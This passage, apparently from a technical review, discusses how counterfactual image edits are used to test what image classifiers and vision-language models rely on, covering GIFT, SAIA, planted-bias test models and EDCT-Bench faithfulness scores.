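| Red metal object | 61.6% (combined by hand) | 70.7% |
| Rubber object | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| Metal object | 24.2% | 37.4% |

The paper gives only a general reason for such shortfalls: image editors can produce unrealistic results, especially in complex scenes or with detailed instructions. The explanations below are inferences from the paper's numbers.

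Objects that remain after a removal probably explain part of the pattern. A scene can contain up to ten objects, in several colours but only two materials, so it usually has one or two purple objects but several metal ones. The editor has to find and erase every object with the relevant colour or material before the label should change. This fits the low scores for the two rules that mention only a material.

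Failed removals alone can't explain a score of 24.2%. Half of the 200 test scenes were labeled "no metal object". Adding one metal object should have changed the label in all of these, which would give a score of 50% even if every removal failed. At least half of the additions must therefore have failed.

A faulty detector would also lower the score. If MiniCPM overlooks a metal object, the editor adds a second one to a scene that already has the right label, and the label doesn't change. For this classifier, however, the correlation score was 88.9%. If errors were equally common in both classes, the detector and the classifier disagreed on only about three of the 200 scenes. For yellow rubber objects and the same type of network, the correlation score was 44.3%, or about 26 disagreements, and the causal effect was still 67.2%.

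The remaining explanations for the low score are the editor and the classifier. The editor may often have drawn dull objects when the instruction mentioned no colour. Or the classifier may have learned to detect a certain amount of shiny surface, since most of its "metal" training scenes probably contained several metal objects. In that case, the low score would be a correct finding about the classifier. The researchers had created the training scenes with Blender, a 3D graphics program, so they could find out which explanation is right by rendering each test scene again with exactly one metal object added.

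Because the scores depend so much on the edit, they are useful only for comparing rules for the same classifier. "Purple cylinder", a wrong rule for a classifier of purple objects, scored 53.0%, more than twice the score of the true rule "metal object" for another classifier. Even for the same classifier, scores can be very close. For the vision transformer trained on metal objects, the true rule scored 37.4% and "red metal object" scored 36.4%, a difference of about two pictures. Their correlation scores were much further apart, at 83.4% and 14.7%, so it makes sense to look at both kinds of score.

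### Generated edits compared with exact ones

Goyal and colleagues measured how much error a generator introduces. Besides the coloured bars, they pasted the same cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always in the same place. A program can make or undo that change exactly, so they knew the true effect. They then estimated that effect with a variational autoencoder, a generator that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. They had trained it to reconstruct pictures with or without the concept.

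| Pictures | Share with the concept in each class | Exact effect | Estimate from two generated pictures | Estimate from one original and one generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Comparing two generated pictures worked well, probably because both contain the generator's usual flaws, which cancel out. Comparing an original with a generated picture missed about half of the effect in most of these cases, and nearly all of it in one. GIFT compares originals with edited pictures, so the same kind of error could lower its scores, although its editors are far better than this autoencoder.

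Two easy checks can reveal a bad generator. Goyal and colleagues first used the class itself as the concept, for example by turning a handwritten 3 into a 9. This should have a large effect, and they got 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. They then used a meaningless concept assigned to pictures at random and got 0.003, close to the expected zero. They warn that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong, but failing either suggests that it is badly wrong.

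*PRISM* (2025) edits medical images from written instructions. As another control, it reconstructs each image without an edit and runs the classifier again, and the logits hardly change. This rules out reconstruction error as the cause of a changed prediction, but the edit itself may still alter more than the named concept. For example, an editor told to add glasses might also smooth the skin. *CASL* proposes to measure such side effects by comparing the change in the intended attribute with the changes in other attributes. Separate classifiers detect those attributes, so the measure misses side effects on any attribute that nobody chose to include.

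The most reliable results come from edits that need no generator, such as tinting skin images with a simple program, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Few concepts can be edited this way. Goyal and colleagues had no exact edit for blond hair in photographs of celebrities, so they compared their estimates with those from a second generator, StarGAN. The estimates mostly agreed, but they would still agree if both generators also added make-up whenever they made the hair blond.

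### When similar models propose and check

Agreement between models is also a concern in GIFT. Besides the captioner and the language model, it uses MiniCPM to detect the concept, another model to find the region to edit, and Stable Diffusion to make the edit. These models learned from broadly similar collections of pictures and text, so they may share associations.

If the detector associates a receding hairline with older men, it may answer "yes" for an old face with a full head of hair, which raises the correlation score. If the editor has the same association, adding a receding hairline may also add wrinkles, which raises the measured causal effect. Neither error would be visible in the scores, but a person could find both by checking a sample of the answers and edits.

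The problem is more obvious in SAIA, the agent that designs its own experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind the agent, proposes an explanation, and a second copy writes the descriptions of the test images. If the proposed explanation is that a classifier recognises teachers by their classrooms, the descriptions may put a blackboard and children in every "classroom" picture, and the classifier could be responding to either. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* acknowledges that the model's expectations may cause confirmation bias. SAIA did worse on models that the researchers had built with unusual associations, such as a detector that responded to aprons mainly when men wore them.

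### Biases planted on purpose

For SAIA, the researchers built 130 models with planted biases, so the correct answer for each model is known. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector. For example, a bird model that depends on beaches returns the full score for a bird only if the attribute detector also finds a beach, and otherwise reduces the score.

Combining two detectors into one model is more reliable than training a network on skewed pictures and assuming that it picked up the bias, since the networks for coloured bars sometimes ignored a strong correlation. Janizek and colleagues did train on skewed pictures, but they measured the actual effect of each feature by intervention before judging their method. The combined models don't need that measurement, but their "beach" is whatever the attribute detector accepts as a beach, which may not match what people would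 call one. Two separate detectors are also a much tidier system than a network that learned everything from photographs.

Ten further models depended on two attributes. Five required both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in 80% of these. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only 20%. The paper suggests that the agent stopped looking once it had found one. Removing one concept at a time would also miss attributes in models of this second kind. If a picture shows a wooden bench on a beach, changing only the wood or only the beach leaves the score unchanged, so neither concept appears to have an effect.

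Bender and colleagues also tested the concept by trying to repair the classifier. After a person marked the direction "tracks" as irrelevant to the type of railway car, the researchers retrained the classifier with edited pictures. Its average accuracy across cars with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. This suggests that the tracks had caused some mistakes, although the evidence would be stronger if they had also retrained the classifier with the same number of edits to an unrelated concept and compared the results.

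### Testing a model's own explanations

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture and explain its answer in words, so it names the concept itself. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, check such explanations by editing the picture. They first record the model's answer and explanation. A language model then picks out the visual features cited in the explanation and writes an editing instruction, such as turning a yellow traffic light green. An image editor makes the change, and the vision-language model answers the same question again. A language model gives one point if the new answer fits the edit and one if the new explanation does, then multiplies the two scores, so a test passes only if both fit.

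On 120 pictures with questions, the average score ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The highest score came with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. When Qwen3 replaced it and also wrote the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.56. Changing the image editor made little difference. Qwen3 may give every model lower scores, or Gemini 2.5 Pro may give higher scores to a related model. Ding and colleagues varied the judge for only one model, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

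A larger version followed in September 2026. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* introduces EDCT-Bench, with 300 pictures and questions about everyday scenes, driving and the position of objects in space. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60, and the other five models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The judge this time was Qwen3, so Gemini's lead here isn't explained by a judge giving higher scores to models from its own family. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The models were generally better at adjusting their answers than their explanations. In one example, the editor replaced the strings of a racket with a solid surface, and the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

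The new version also checks the edits with a program that outlines the object and accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it have. The second limit allows large changes to the background, but two people who inspected 128 edits agreed with the program's decision on 90% and 95% of them, and with each other on 87%. On the final scores, the automatic judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

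In 2025, the researchers held that altering a feature an explanation cites as decisive must change the classifier's answer. The most important change in the 2026 paper is that it drops this requirement when other evidence is sufficient. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights need not change the answer, as long as the new explanation no longer mentions them.

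This is fairer to the models, but it makes the test easier to pass. A model that never used the headlights would pass by giving the same answer after they are removed and no longer mentioning them. The paper acknowledges this limit and treats a pass only as the absence of a detected inconsistency. Removing the tyres and windscreen, first with the headlights in place and then without them, would show whether the headlights alone can support the answer.
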